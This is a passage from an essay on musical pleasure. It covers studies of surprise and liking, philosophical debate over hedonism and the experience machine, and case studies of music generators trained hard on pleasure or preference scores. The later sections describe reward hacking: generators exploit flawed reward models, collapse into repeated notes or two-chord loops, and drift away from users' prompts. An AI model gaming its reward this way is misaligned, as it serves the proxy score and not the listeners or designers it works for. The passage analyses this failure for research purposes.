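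Brain readings can also fail to distinguish pleasure from surprise. Ueno and Shimada (2024), in *Neural Mechanism of Musical Pleasure Induced by Prediction Errors*, recorded EEG from 15 listeners and found that fast brain rhythms at the front of the head grew stronger with both reported pleasure and the surprise calculated by IDyOM. A music generator rewarded for those rhythms could raise its score by making surprising music, whether or not anyone enjoyed it.

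### Melodies

An older theory, developed by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne in the 1960s and 1970s, makes the simpler prediction that people most like things of intermediate complexity, so a graph of liking against complexity forms an arch. *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 43 listeners with 55 single-line melodies from real pieces. Each melody lasted about 30 seconds and was played on a synthesised flute. The study used IDyOM, trained on 903 folk songs and Bach chorales.

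Liking peaked at intermediate levels of both surprise and uncertainty, and a second group of 27 people showed the same pattern. But the curve is shallow and lopsided. In the first group, a curve explained 26.3 per cent of the variation in liking and a straight downward line explained 25.3 per cent. The published coefficients put the peak about 1.2 standard deviations below the average surprise of the melodies, so "intermediate" here means rather simple. The combined effect of surprise and uncertainty that Cheung's team found in chords appeared only weakly (p = 0.06).

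*Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies*, a 2023 paper, reports that numerous studies have found that pleasure generally peaks at moderate predictability. A 2017 review by Chmiel and Schubert found a full rise and fall in only 15 of 57 studies, though another 35 showed a steady rise or a steady fall that could be one side of that pattern.

Newer results are also mixed. In *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2023) played 50 of the same melodies to 24 people in a brain scanner. The interaction between surprise and uncertainty was clear this time, and liking again peaked at intermediate uncertainty. For surprise alone, liking fell as surprise rose, and the most surprising melodies got low ratings even when uncertainty was low. The researchers suspect that the scanner's noise made people prefer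 calmer music.

*Relationships Between Surprise, Liking, and Error Perception in Musical Listening* (Korkor, Noreika and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failure to find the arch. The researchers took short melodies and replaced one note in each with up to 20 alternatives, from the most likely to the very improbable. In three experiments with 380 people in total, listeners liked the most predictable versions best, even for phrases from Charlie Parker's jazz solos, where the researchers had expected more tolerance for unlikely notes.

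Listeners did accept less probable notes in jazz before calling them mistakes. A note had an even chance of being heard as an error once its probability fell to about 1 in 114 in the first experiment's classical-style melodies, and to about 1 in 1,400 in the jazz experiment. The design may have biased listeners against surprising notes, since the researchers had warned them that there might be errors and asked about liking, surprise and errors on the same page. The melodies also lasted only a few seconds, which left no time to build on the surprise of a single altered note. Even so, the result is evidence against any simple rule that a bit of surprise adds pleasure.

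In all these experiments, people disliked music in which nearly everything was surprising. The results for very predictable music conflict, and this matters a great deal for a system that maximises pleasure.

### Whether a loop would win

Cheung's team later reanalysed the chord ratings in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (2024) and published the fitted weights. Let S be surprise and U uncertainty, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Leaving out the other features that the researchers controlled for, the predicted pleasantness is roughly

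−0.32 S − 0.14 U − 0.12 S × U

| | Predictable context (U = −1) | Uncertain context (U = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chord (S = −1) | +0.34 | +0.30 |
| Surprising chord (S = +1) | −0.06 | −0.58 |

Because of the interaction, a surprising chord reduces pleasure far less in a predictable context than in an uncertain one, but it usually still reduces it. By this formula, surprise adds pleasure only when uncertainty is more than about 2.7 standard deviations below average. If uncertainty followed a normal distribution, fewer than one chord in 200 would meet that condition. The deceptive cadence may be one of them, but most surprising chords are not.

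This formula describes a saddle-shaped surface with no peak, so its highest point lies at the edge of whatever range of music the system is allowed to use. In nearly every context, the system would do best by choosing the least surprising chord, and uncertainty would then hardly matter. A short loop would score very well, because surprise and uncertainty would both be close to zero once listeners had learned it. A single repeated chord would score about as well as anything the system could write.

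Gold's arch implies the opposite, because liking falls again as melodies become simpler than the peak, so a loop would be liked less. Neither prediction is based on data about loops. The most predictable progression in the chord study still averaged about 3.6 bits of surprise per chord, and Gold and colleagues note that they excluded very simple stimuli such as repeated tones and scales. A system that settled on a loop by following the chord formula would be over-optimising, because it would be applying the formula far outside the range of music from which it was derived.

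The learning theory does rule the loop out, for reasons that don't depend on either curve. Once listeners know a loop, they have nothing left to learn from it, and Gold's listeners did like melodies less when they heard the same set seven times. If learning is the source of the pleasure, listeners would always understand the best sound only partly. It would establish patterns they could pick up within seconds, vary them over minutes, and leave some larger order for them to discover. A good generator of such sounds would need many of a composer's skills.

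A learning theory supports the view that the most pleasurable sound would still be music only if listeners enjoy the learning itself. Korkor's listeners seemed content with melodies that did exactly what they expected. Huron's theory allows for this, since it holds that correct predictions are rewarding even when they teach the listener nothing. On his account, a predictable loop would stay pleasurable unless something else, such as boredom, intervened.

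### Auditory cheesecake

People have long looked for pleasing sounds, so the history of music may count as evidence. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake". He argued that humans evolved tastes for things like the sweetness of ripe fruit and the creaminess of fat, then invented cheesecake, which supplies all of them in concentrated form. He thought music does the same for abilities such as understanding speech, recognising emotional cries and controlling movement, which evolved for other purposes. On this view, music is a technology for producing pleasure, and the rest of human life would change little if it vanished.

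Pinker meant to play down music's importance, but his claim supports the view that maximal pleasure would still be musical. If he is right, existing music is the product of optimising pleasure. Musicians tried things, kept what listeners enjoyed and passed it on, so listeners served the same function as the reward model does for the piano generator. After thousands of years, the results of that search, including ragas, fugues and disco, are still music.

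Many music researchers reject Pinker's account. Aniruddh Patel agrees that music is an invention but compares it to the control of fire, another invention that changed how people live. Daniel Levitin argues in *This Is Your Brain on Music* (2006) that music is too old and too widespread to be a by-product. In 2021 two groups of researchers published rival theories that give music a biological function. Savage and colleagues proposed that it evolved to bond people together. Mehr and colleagues proposed that it evolved partly as a way for groups to show their strength to outsiders and for parents to show infants that they are paying attention.

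These replies weaken the historical evidence. If music also had to keep dancers together or settle a baby, its makers were never optimising only for pleasure. A lullaby that thrilled the baby, for example, would have failed to settle it. In that case, the music they made doesn't show where a search for pleasure alone would lead.

Musicians also searched only a narrow range of sounds. They worked with voices, hands and the instruments they had, and they usually started from music they already knew, which strongly biased their search towards music. A generator that can output any waveform doesn't face the same limits, so thousands of years of human music can't show that it would keep making music.

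### Sounds outside the models

The same difficulty applies to the experiments, because their models were built for music and fitted to it. IDyOM works on notes and chords, so it can't give a cat's purr a surprise value or predict how pleasant people would find it. The experiments also cover a narrow range of music. Cheung's team used Western pop, and warns that a chord is surprising or pleasant only relative to others in that style. Gold's team trained its model on folk songs and chorales and turned away volunteers who listed jazz or atonal music among their favourites.

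More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, because these experiments only explain why people like some pieces of music more than others. To test the claim that the most pleasurable sound is musical, researchers would have to compare music with sounds that aren't music.

Some pleasure in sound also seems to need little knowledge of musical structure. In the 2024 reanalysis, Cheung and colleagues compared IDyOM with a model that processes audio directly and retains only the last few seconds. Listeners rated chords as more pleasant when they contrasted with the preceding sound, by about 0.19 standard deviations for each standard deviation of contrast. They rated chords as less pleasant when they were surprising given knowledge of the style. The two effects were independent, so contrast alone might make a sound more pleasant, although the study tested only chords.

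Not all music depends on expectation. *Understanding Design Features of Music and Language* gives the example of musique concrète, which composers assemble from recorded sounds such as trains and slamming doors. If people can enjoy a sound collage without predicting what comes next, expectation isn't necessary for pleasure in sound, and the argument no longer shows that a highly pleasurable sound must have learnable structure.

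A defender can reply that the theory of learning didn't come from music alone. People also find it rewarding to identify a blurry picture or work out the meaning of an invented word, so there is independent reason to expect a very pleasing sound to give listeners something to learn. But a system restricted to audio and rewarded for the pleasure of learning might produce a detective story read aloud, which also has patterns, false leads and a solution, instead of music. The defender would still need to explain why patterns of pitch and rhythm please more than other patterns, and none of these experiments compared them.

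The obvious next step is to vary surprise and uncertainty separately and see what people enjoy. In real melodies the two are correlated, at about 0.48 in the 2023 study. Gold and colleagues warn that if a sequence separates them, listeners might not perceive it as music.

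## The view that real pleasure is no failure

Whether pleasure depends on musical structure matters only if losing the structure would be bad. Suppose a system that searches all possible sounds settles on a low hum, and people enjoy it more than anything they have heard. They don't tire of it, and it does them no harm. Critics may say the hum isn't music. A hedonist can agree and ask what the listeners have lost.

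The answer also affects whether this counts as wireheading. The system's builders failed if they wanted music and used pleasure as a sign of it, but the hum is a complete success if they wanted pleasure and thought of music as a way to get it.

### Two kinds of hedonism

Hedonists about wellbeing hold that pleasure and pain alone determine how good a person's life is for that person. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, they can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves a life, but only because of effects such as the pleasure it brings. They would value music the same way. If the hum gives someone more pleasure over a lifetime than music would have, after subtracting any boredom and any other pleasures it displaces, that person is better off with the hum. How the pleasure is produced makes no difference, so a drug or a headset that stimulated the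 brain would do just as well.

Few philosophers hold this view today, as Bramble admits in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, which tries to revive it. Bramble thinks the best reason for it is that something can benefit or harm us only if it affects how our experience feels. If the missing music never makes a listener's experience worse, it is hard to say how its absence has harmed them.

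Hedonism about aesthetic value, which concerns objects rather than lives, holds that an object's aesthetic value is its power to please us "in a certain way". Van der Berg describes it this way in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics* and calls it the dominant view among philosophers of art. The reference to "a certain way" is essential because a sleeping pill can please people without being beautiful. Matthen, in *The Pleasure of Art*, quotes Edward Bullough's 1912 remark that hedonists equate beauty with pleasure but can't say that all pleasure is beauty. They therefore have to say which pleasures count.

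Matthen's answer is pleasure that motivates someone to continue the activity that produces it, such as following a piece of music. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic*, the prevailing view is that aesthetic value also depends on what we can perceive in the object. By these standards, the hum could have more aesthetic value than any symphony if people enjoyed listening to it. If it merely soothed people who were paying no attention, it would have little or none. The headset would add nothing to the song's aesthetic value, because the extra pleasure would come from the current.

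A person can hold either kind of hedonism without the other. A critic might think that a song's value lies entirely in the pleasure of hearing it, but that friendship improves a life even when it isn't pleasant. This critic could call the hum a masterpiece and still advise people not to neglect their friends for it. Someone else might think that only pleasure makes a life go well, but that a Bach fugue is excellent even if nobody enjoys it. That person could consider the hum worthless as art and still think it better to listen to than the fugue.

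### Whose pleasure counts

Aesthetic hedonists also disagree about whose pleasure sets the standard. In the simplest version each listener sets their own, so a generator personalised for one user can't go wrong as long as that user is pleased. Van der Berg reports that most hedonists find this too permissive and appeal instead to ideal judges, an idea from David Hume. If the ideal judges found the hum tedious, millions of people could love it and still be mistaken about its value.

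Painful art causes a different problem, because a requiem can leave listeners shaken without making them feel good, and many would still say it was worth hearing. Some hedonists therefore count any experience that people value for its own sake. The philosopher James Shelley objects that pleasure then no longer explains why the work is valuable. The choice would matter to an engineer, because a system that rewarded only pleasant feelings might never produce the requiem, but rewarding all worthwhile experiences would mean no longer maximising pleasure.

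Shelley has also asked how a hedonist can object to overrating a work, since people who overrate a song presumably enjoy it more. A headset that made someone adore a mediocre song would be an extreme case. *Building a Better Aesthetic Hedonism* answers that hedonists should consider a person's whole aesthetic life, in which judging works correctly can be worth some short-term loss of pleasure. For instance, a listener who adored every song would have no reason to look for better ones. This is a good reply as long as better songs would bring more pleasure later, but the headset could remove that advantage by making every song equally thrilling.

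### Pearce's engineered bliss

David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (Pearce, 2026) defends engineered happiness but not wireheading by electrode. Pearce proposes raising the hedonic set-point, the level of mood to which people tend to return after good and bad events. He cites estimates from twin studies that genes account for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in long-term wellbeing, and wants to change those genes while leaving thought, motivation and relationships intact. Some people are already unusually cheerful and function well, so a high set-point can coexist with these abilities and attachments.

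Pearce does not discuss a music system. The proposal would change the listener rather than the music. A person with a higher set-point could go on listening to string quartets, so the proposal does not support replacing them with a hum.

Pearce also considers the objection that engineered happiness is a biological version of reward hacking. Pearce replies that an AI's reward is a proxy that outside designers chose for their own goal, and the AI exploits the gap between the two. Human pleasure has no such gap because it is the organism's own evaluation of its state, not an approximate measure of flourishing picked by a designer.

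This view may be right about a person, but it doesn't apply to a music generator, which has outside designers who train it on a proxy. By Pearce's own account, a generator that exploits its reward model is reward hacking.

Pearce concedes that the comparison contains a real warning. A genetic change that increased liking but eliminated wanting would leave people feeling good but unmotivated to do anything, and Pearce counts this as wireheading in the bad sense. A strict hedonist would find that judgment hard to accept, because such people, if safe and well fed, would have all the pleasure anyone could want for them.

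### Varied euphoria

*Wireheading Done Right* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2016), published by the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, defends wireheading more directly. It begins with the problems with pursuing pleasure crudely. Drugs lose their effect with repeated use and leave the opposite mood behind, so too much of something calming leads to lasting low-level anxiety. Pleasure can also trap people in a single activity. Stimulants reinforce whatever someone is doing at the time, and Gómez-Emilsson lists music among the things that people on methamphetamine may repeat for tens of hours.

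Gómez-Emilsson distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria comes from stimulants or the anticipation of something great, slow euphoria from opioids or a hug, and spiritual euphoria from philosophy, meditation or psychedelics. He proposes re-engineering the brain so that each kind temporarily weakens its own appeal and makes another kind easier to feel. In his example, two imaginary people, Link and Leona, are full of energy in the morning, creative and mystical in the afternoon, and blissfully relaxed at night. They never feel compelled to stay in one state, and they keep learning.

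Nobody has built or tested anything like this. Gómez-Emilsson also accepts that electrodes in the nucleus accumbens produce bliss that doesn't fade, which fits badly with the fact that the patients mostly couldn't tell whether the current was on.

In music, the proposal counts against the hum or any other fixed sound. A system that followed it might play something rousing, then something strange, then something restful, as many concert programmes do. But a strict hedonist values variety only because it keeps pleasure from fading or becoming a trap. The pleasure of the imaginary hum never fades or becomes a trap, so the hedonist would prefer variety only if it were more pleasant.

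### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism about wellbeing is a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. In his 1989 version, a machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would enter for the rest of your life and forget doing so. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If only pleasure mattered, you should enter, but most people say they wouldn't. Many philosophers concluded that contact with reality must be valuable in itself.

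De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suggested instead that people may simply prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard reversed the story by telling students that they had been in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. In the most quoted result, only 3 of 24 chose reality. But Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, notes that real life in this version meant a maximum-security prison. That gave students another reason to stay, so the figure can't show how strong the bias is. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also suggests risk aversion as an explanation.

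*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a better test. Weijers gave Nozick's story to 79 students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. Weijers then tried to remove the sources of bias. In the final version, students said what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, and 55 per cent chose the machine, 40 percentage points more than with Nozick's story. Weijers attributes 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, 12 to deciding for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. Attachment to the status quo thus seems to explain part of the reluctance to choose the machine, but probably not most of it. Weijers concludes that the improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

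Other people may matter more than reality as such. In the 2018 experiments, 42 per cent of 140 American adults said that entering a machine would be best for them. In a second group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent said so. The machines would still have provided only simulated company. Many people who refuse Nozick's offer may therefore do so because they don't want to leave their family and friends.

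Nozick's machine is also an imperfect test of the hum. The machine could give someone the experience of hearing every note of the finest concert ever played, without any performers, whereas the hum is a real sound that contains no music.

*Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world, much as the headset would leave someone listening to a real song. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill raises the different question of whether it matters that our feelings suit our situation. For the headset, the question would be whether it matters that a thrill suits the song.

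In 2021 the philosopher Inglis described a machine that supplies a constant high like heroin's, without a simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent of participants thought we should want a future in which every sentient being is connected to it. This may be weaker evidence against the hum than it seems, because the question was about everyone's future, and moral objections may have influenced the answers. Some participants may also have imagined the high as boring or disgusting, although Inglis described it as pure pleasure.

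None of these surveys can settle what is good for people, because a majority can prefer something that isn't good for them. At most, they weaken the claim that nearly everyone rejects hedonism on reflection.

### What else music might be for

Anyone who thinks the hum leaves something out should be able to say what. It might be achievement, because a device could give a pianist the pride of having spent a winter learning a fugue without making them able to play it. It might also be understanding, since a listener who notices a theme returning upside down has learned something about the piece.

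Whether music communicates depends on where it came from. Suppose a woman writes a song for a dying friend, and a generator trained on predicted enjoyment happens to produce the same notes. Both might move the friend equally, but he would learn what she wanted to say only from her song.

Shared activity brings pleasures that are hard to get by aiming at them. Van der Berg describes joining a drum circle on a Vancouver beach and concentrating on keeping time with the group. The drumming goes well and brings a burst of pleasure, but turning to savour it breaks the drummer's focus, and both the rhythm and the pleasure disappear. Dominic Lopes uses cases like this to argue that pleasure can't always be what motivates people to act on aesthetic reasons. A hedonist about wellbeing can accept this and tell people to concentrate on the drumming. An outside system could pursue the pleasure for them,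 but it would have to get them to drum together unless it could produce the same feeling some other way.

Reybrouck and Eerola (2022), in *Musical Enjoyment and Reward*, group many such goods under eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for living well rather than just feeling good. They want listeners to move from hedonic pleasure towards eudaimonic listening, in which music contributes to personal growth, self-reflection and a sense of purpose, among other things. Sad music is their main example, because some people use it to think honestly about themselves. They treat listening as a learnable skill.

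Reybrouck and Eerola also describe something close to wireheading in ordinary listeners. They think listeners who make reward their ultimate aim risk losing sight of a goal and pursuing the means to it, which psychologists call "medium maximization". They add that these listeners may seek ever stronger stimulation in a way that resembles addiction.

Their paper is theoretical, and they say eudaimonic listening still needs more substantial empirical support. An engineer also couldn't train a system to encourage such listening just by rewarding activity in the brain's reward system, since the hum might produce the same reading.

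Hedonists can reply that people value growth and companionship because these things make life more pleasant. The philosopher Willem van der Deijl takes a position in between, arguing that only what affects our experience can make our lives better or worse, but that novelty, compassion and aesthetic value in experience count as well as pleasure. On this view, the hum could be worse for a listener than a string quartet even if it were more pleasant, because the experience would be poorer, but a perfect simulation of the quartet would be no worse than the real thing.

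### Where the defence applies

The hedonist defence assumes that somebody enjoys something more. The table applies it to the hum and to the failures described earlier.

| Case | What rises | Is the listener better off? | Does the sound have more aesthetic value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hum that people love listening to | Enjoyment | Yes | Yes, more than the music it replaced |
| A headset that stimulates the brain during a song | Enjoyment | Yes | No |
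| Songs that people replay compulsively without enjoying them more | Play count | No | No |
| A piano generator that exploits its reward model | Predicted enjoyment | No | No |
| A streaming service that logs fake plays | Reported plays | No | No |

The third column gives the verdict of a hedonist about wellbeing, and the fourth that of a hedonist about aesthetic value. The two disagree about the headset, so anyone who defends bypassing the music has to say which kind of hedonism they mean.

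Neither kind excuses reward hacking or tampering when the score rises and nobody enjoys anything more. A hedonist should object to the piano generator at least as strongly as a musician would, because the musician might find some interest in its repetitive pieces, while the hedonist sees no value in extra points without extra pleasure. The only complication would be a system with pleasure-like states of its own, which a hedonist would also have to count.

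A flaw in the reward model can also lead to music that people like. If the generator filled its pieces with a bass figure that the reward model overrated, and listeners turned out to love it, a hedonist would have no complaint. But the company would need evidence of their enjoyment other than the score it had trained on, because that score would have risen whether or not they liked the music.

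## What music generators produce when trained hard on a pleasure score

Training a music generator lightly on predicted enjoyment usually makes listeners like its music more, but training it hard tends to make the music repetitive. Since 2016, engineers have tuned generators on various scores, with piano pieces, folk tunes, live accompaniment and full recordings, but most of them tested only the lightly trained version on listeners.

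### Two hundred rounds at the piano

Jonason and colleagues trained their piano generator for 200 rounds, with 64 new clips in each. The run took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

The trained generator left fewer gaps than the original, which sometimes wrote clips with very few notes or none. Most of the trained generator's clips had around 70 notes. Its clips also had more notes sounding together, a wider range of pitches and more notes in the low octaves. They were softer overall, with more contrast between loud and soft.

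Fourteen people from a university computer science department then rated clips from 1 to 10 without knowing which generator had made them. Clips from the original generator averaged about 4.1, and those from the trained generator averaged about 1.2 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 1.8). The sample is small and far from typical of listeners, but for these people real enjoyment rose along with predicted enjoyment.

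The predicted scores for the trained clips were probably too high. Many of the clips scored higher than the professional recordings used for comparison, including performances by Vladimir Ashkenazy and Keith Jarrett. Listeners' average rating of about 5.3 doesn't suggest that the clips were better than those performances, though the listeners rated no real recordings, so we can't compare them directly. Jonason and colleagues attribute the high scores to the predictor's limits rather than the generator's ability.

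### A thousand rounds

The researchers then trained for 1,000 rounds, once with the KL penalty and once without it, and predicted enjoyment rose further. To check variety, they had each generator write 1,000 pieces and averaged the piano rolls, which are charts of the notes with time running across and pitch running upwards. The average is a blur if the pieces differ, but it shows a pattern if they use the same notes at the same moments. The pattern was clearer the harder the researchers had trained the generator.

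The listening test covered only the 200-round generator, so nobody rated the clips from these longer runs. The experiment therefore shows that the clips became less varied, but not whether they became less enjoyable. Any one of the later ten-second clips might be the most enjoyable the system ever produced, but the next one would sound much the same.

This kind of collapse can happen even with a perfect predictor. Suppose one clip scores 8.0 and 1,000 others score 7.9. Without a KL penalty, the generator gets the highest average score by producing the 8.0 clip every time. Now add a penalty with β set to 0.1, and suppose the original generator was equally likely to produce any of these clips. The best clip is then only 2.7 times as likely as each of the others, and the generator produces it about once in 370 attempts. The penalty preserves variety, which the score doesn't reward because it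 measures one clip at a time.

### An accompanist with two chords

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case of musical failure. As someone plays a melody live on a keyboard, the system chooses chords to accompany it without knowing which note comes next.

Its reward measures whether the chords fit the melody, not whether anyone enjoys them, so the results apply to pleasure scores only by analogy. The researchers trained several networks to recognise which chords belong with which tune, and used their combined score as most of the reward. They compared four sets of chords for the same test melodies:

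| Source of the chords | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only to imitate existing songs | 0.37 | 29.5 |
| ReaLchords, trained further on the reward for fit | 0.48 | 21.0 |
| The new system, rewarded for fit and realism | 0.50 | 26.6 |
| The songs' own chords | 0.73 | 27.9 |

Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord being played. Variety is the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different chord sequences a set contains. ReaLchords is an earlier system that the researchers rebuilt for comparison. Rewarding fit made its harmony much better than the imitator's but reduced its variety by almost a third. On tunes from a collection that none of the systems had trained on, variety fell by nearly half.

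The chords also became plainer. Chords in the original songs contained 3.28 different notes on average, while those from systems trained without a reward for realism averaged almost exactly 3, the number in a basic major or minor chord.

The ReaLchords reward included a penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but alternating between two chords never triggers it. One musician complained that the system "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

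Simple chords probably score well because the system has to choose each chord before it receives the next melody note. A plain chord built on the main note of the key fits many possible continuations of the melody, while a more unusual chord fits fewer.

Wu and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the accompanist close to a second model that could see the whole melody, but it didn't prevent the collapse. They gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001, so a heavier one might have preserved more variety, perhaps with worse harmony.

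To solve this, the researchers added a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the system's chord sequences from those in real songs. The accompanist earns extra reward when the discriminator classifies its chords as real. The two networks train together, so if the accompanist falls into a repetitive pattern, the discriminator can learn to recognise it and the pattern stops earning the extra reward. But if the discriminator learned too fast, the accompanist would never earn this reward and would get no useful signal from it. After a short warm-up, the researchers therefore updated the discriminator only when the accompanist had recently been earning enough of this reward.

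The discriminator is a music prior that adapts during training, unlike a fixed copy of the original model. Its weight needs balancing too. When the researchers doubled it, harmony fell from 0.50 to 0.46 and variety didn't improve.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with the imitator, ReaLchords and the new system without knowing which was which. They rated how quickly each system adapted, how much control they felt they had, and how well the harmony matched their melody. The new system got the highest average rating on all three, but its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant only for adaptation and control.

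The musician with the two chords said the harmony was fine but the result was a little boring. This is one of the few reactions on record to an over-optimised music system. The player tired of a simple loop within a few minutes, although the formula from the Billboard chord study implied that such a loop could be as pleasing as anything else. But someone trying to improvise may want more from the chords than someone only listening.

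### Rules against repetition

Engineers expected repetition from the start. In 2016, Natasha Jaques and colleagues presented RL Tuner, which rewarded a network trained to predict the next note of a melody for following rules of composition. According to *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), these rules included staying in key, repeating short motifs and not repeating single notes too often. RL Tuner also used a KL penalty, which discouraged the network from drifting far from its original predictions. RL-Duet, a 2020 accompaniment system, subtracted a point whenever a note recurred too many times.

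Cideron and colleagues point out that rules like these can be incomplete or contradict one another. Learning the reward from listeners should avoid the problem, because people dislike tedious music and a reward model can learn this from their choices. Gwern Branwen tried this with folk tunes in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. Branwen expected repetition to be easy to penalise, for example when the same symbol appeared 20 times in a row.

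The generator was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on tunes in ABC notation, which writes music as text, with a few header lines for the title, metre and key, then letters for the notes. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Branwen listened to pairs of generated tunes for about ten seconds each and chose the better one, making about 7,400 comparisons in more than 40 hours. Branwen trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the generator on the reward model's scores. The cycle was repeated about 23 times.

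Many of the runs collapsed. Branwen published 13 examples, and most begin like normal tunes, with a plausible title, a metre and a key. One called "Portsmouth" then repeats the note C dozens of times, goes through a long stretch of C, G and E, and finally alternates between G and A until the sample cuts off. "Jenny" hardly leaves C. "CreamPot" has bar after bar of six Cs, and some bars with seven, too many for its metre. One of the two samples titled "Polonäs", a Swedish spelling of polonaise, consists entirely of G.

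Others keep a little more of a tune. "The Humors of Castleconnell" settles into repeating a four-bar phrase whose first three bars are identical. "Ballydesmond" repeats a single five-note bar many times before a second section that rarely leaves A. Two of the examples no longer work as notation. They contain almost nothing but the letter g, line breaks and stray punctuation, and one gives its metre as "g".

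The reward model apparently failed to learn that exact repetition is bad. Branwen tried to correct it with a script that automatically marked broken or blacklisted tunes as losers, but this may have made things worse. Broken tunes came to dominate the data, and Branwen suspects that the model learned to detect faulty notation instead of dull music. Poor training settings may also have contributed, so we can't attribute every collapse to the score.

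The KL penalty did not help either. Branwen had weakened it because it seemed to stop the generator from exploring. Going back to a stronger penalty changed only the timing of the collapse. The generator would stay steady for a long while and then collapse all at once.

For a final test, Branwen stopped a run shortly before the expected collapse and compared its tunes blind with those of the untuned model. Branwen preferred the tuned version in 93 of 210 pairs (44 per cent), close enough to half that the difference could be due to chance. Unlike the piano generator, this system collapsed repeatedly without clearly improving.

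### Music that ignores the prompt

Google DeepMind had far more data for MusicRL. It released its text-to-music system MusicLM to the public, gave users two 20-second clips for each prompt, and let them award a trophy to the one they liked better. It didn't tell users what to listen for. Cideron and colleagues collected 300,000 of these choices, trained a reward model on them, and trained MusicLM to produce clips with higher reward scores.

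The researchers stopped training after 2,000 steps, a decision based partly on listening to the results. Raters preferred this version to the original in 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Its score on an automatic measure of how well a clip fits its prompt had fallen only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. With more training, the preference score kept rising, but the music matched the prompt much less well.

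This was probably possible because the preference score hardly depended on the prompt. Cideron and colleagues trained another reward model without the prompts, and it predicted users' choices about as well. Users preferred the clip in each pair that fitted the prompt better only 51.6 per cent of the time.

A generator trained on such a score gets very little reward for playing a tango when someone asks for one. If one polished style scores well with every prompt, hard training will favour that style whatever the user types. This would be diversity collapse across prompts. We can't tell from a falling match score whether it happened here, or what the over-trained clips sounded like.

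MusicLM produces audio directly, so it could in principle have drifted further from music than a system that writes notes. Its developers had good reason to stop training early, so there was little chance to find out how far it would have drifted.

### How often the scores are right

MusicRL's reward model picked the user's favourite in 60 per cent of the pairs of clips it hadn't trained on, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When members of the team judged 156 pairs themselves, they also agreed with the users only 60 per cent of the time. People disagree about music much more than about text summaries, for which Cideron and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73 to 77 per cent.

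This disagreement limits how accurate any predictor can be. If a proportion p of listeners prefer the first clip in a pair, two listeners chosen at random will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 0.6, p must be about 0.72. A perfect predictor of majority taste would therefore match an individual's choice about 72 per cent of the time. This limit is lower if some pairs divide listeners more than others. Only a predictor that had information about the particular listener could exceed it.

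*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that covers a wider range of music. It collected 4,027 human judgments of pairs from 23 music generators, and annotators judged 500 of the pairs again. The new judgments of musical quality matched the old ones 75.2 per cent of the time. If we treat that as agreement between two individuals, a model could predict at most about 85 per cent of the judgments. The paper reports that even a strong general-purpose model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to exceed 80 per cent. Newer models may do better, but these figures leave little room for improvement.

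Human judgments are expensive, so Ma and colleagues also had an AI model, Qwen3-Omni, label 110,000 pairs. They trained their reward model first on these labels and then on human judgments. Any generator trained on the reward model's scores would be partly optimising an approximation of Qwen3-Omni's predictions about what people like.

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is also weak evidence of how well it will work during hard training, which can lead a generator to make sounds unlike any the reward model learned from.

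In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) give the best measurement of the gap between a predictor's scores and listeners' choices. They trained an aesthetics predictor on 2,301 ratings of AI-generated music, then used it to train a text-to-music system from Adobe Research. The predictor scored the trained version higher than the original on 85.2 per cent of prompts, but twenty-one people who compared five-second excerpts preferred it only 60.2 per cent of the time.

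Some of that gap only reflects differences in taste, which pull any human win rate towards 50 per cent. Bai and colleagues also built a second version of the system, which they rewarded for making each piece statistically similar to a collection of licensed recordings and never trained on the predictor. It won 78.3 per cent of the time according to the predictor, and 61.0 per cent according to people. Training directly on the predictor had therefore added seven points to the predicted win rate without any improvement that listeners could hear. The researchers suspect that the first version had partly overfitted to the predictor.

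The same project suggests a way to protect variety. Rewarding each piece separately for its similarity to the recordings reduced the Vendi score by an average of 17.7 per cent. When the reward instead compared a whole batch of pieces with the collection, the score fell by only 3.2 per cent. A thousand copies of one good piece don't resemble a varied collection, so a generator that repeats itself earns a lower reward when the whole batch is judged. Rewarding variety alone raised the Vendi score by 41 per cent but distorted the music.

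### Preference and effect

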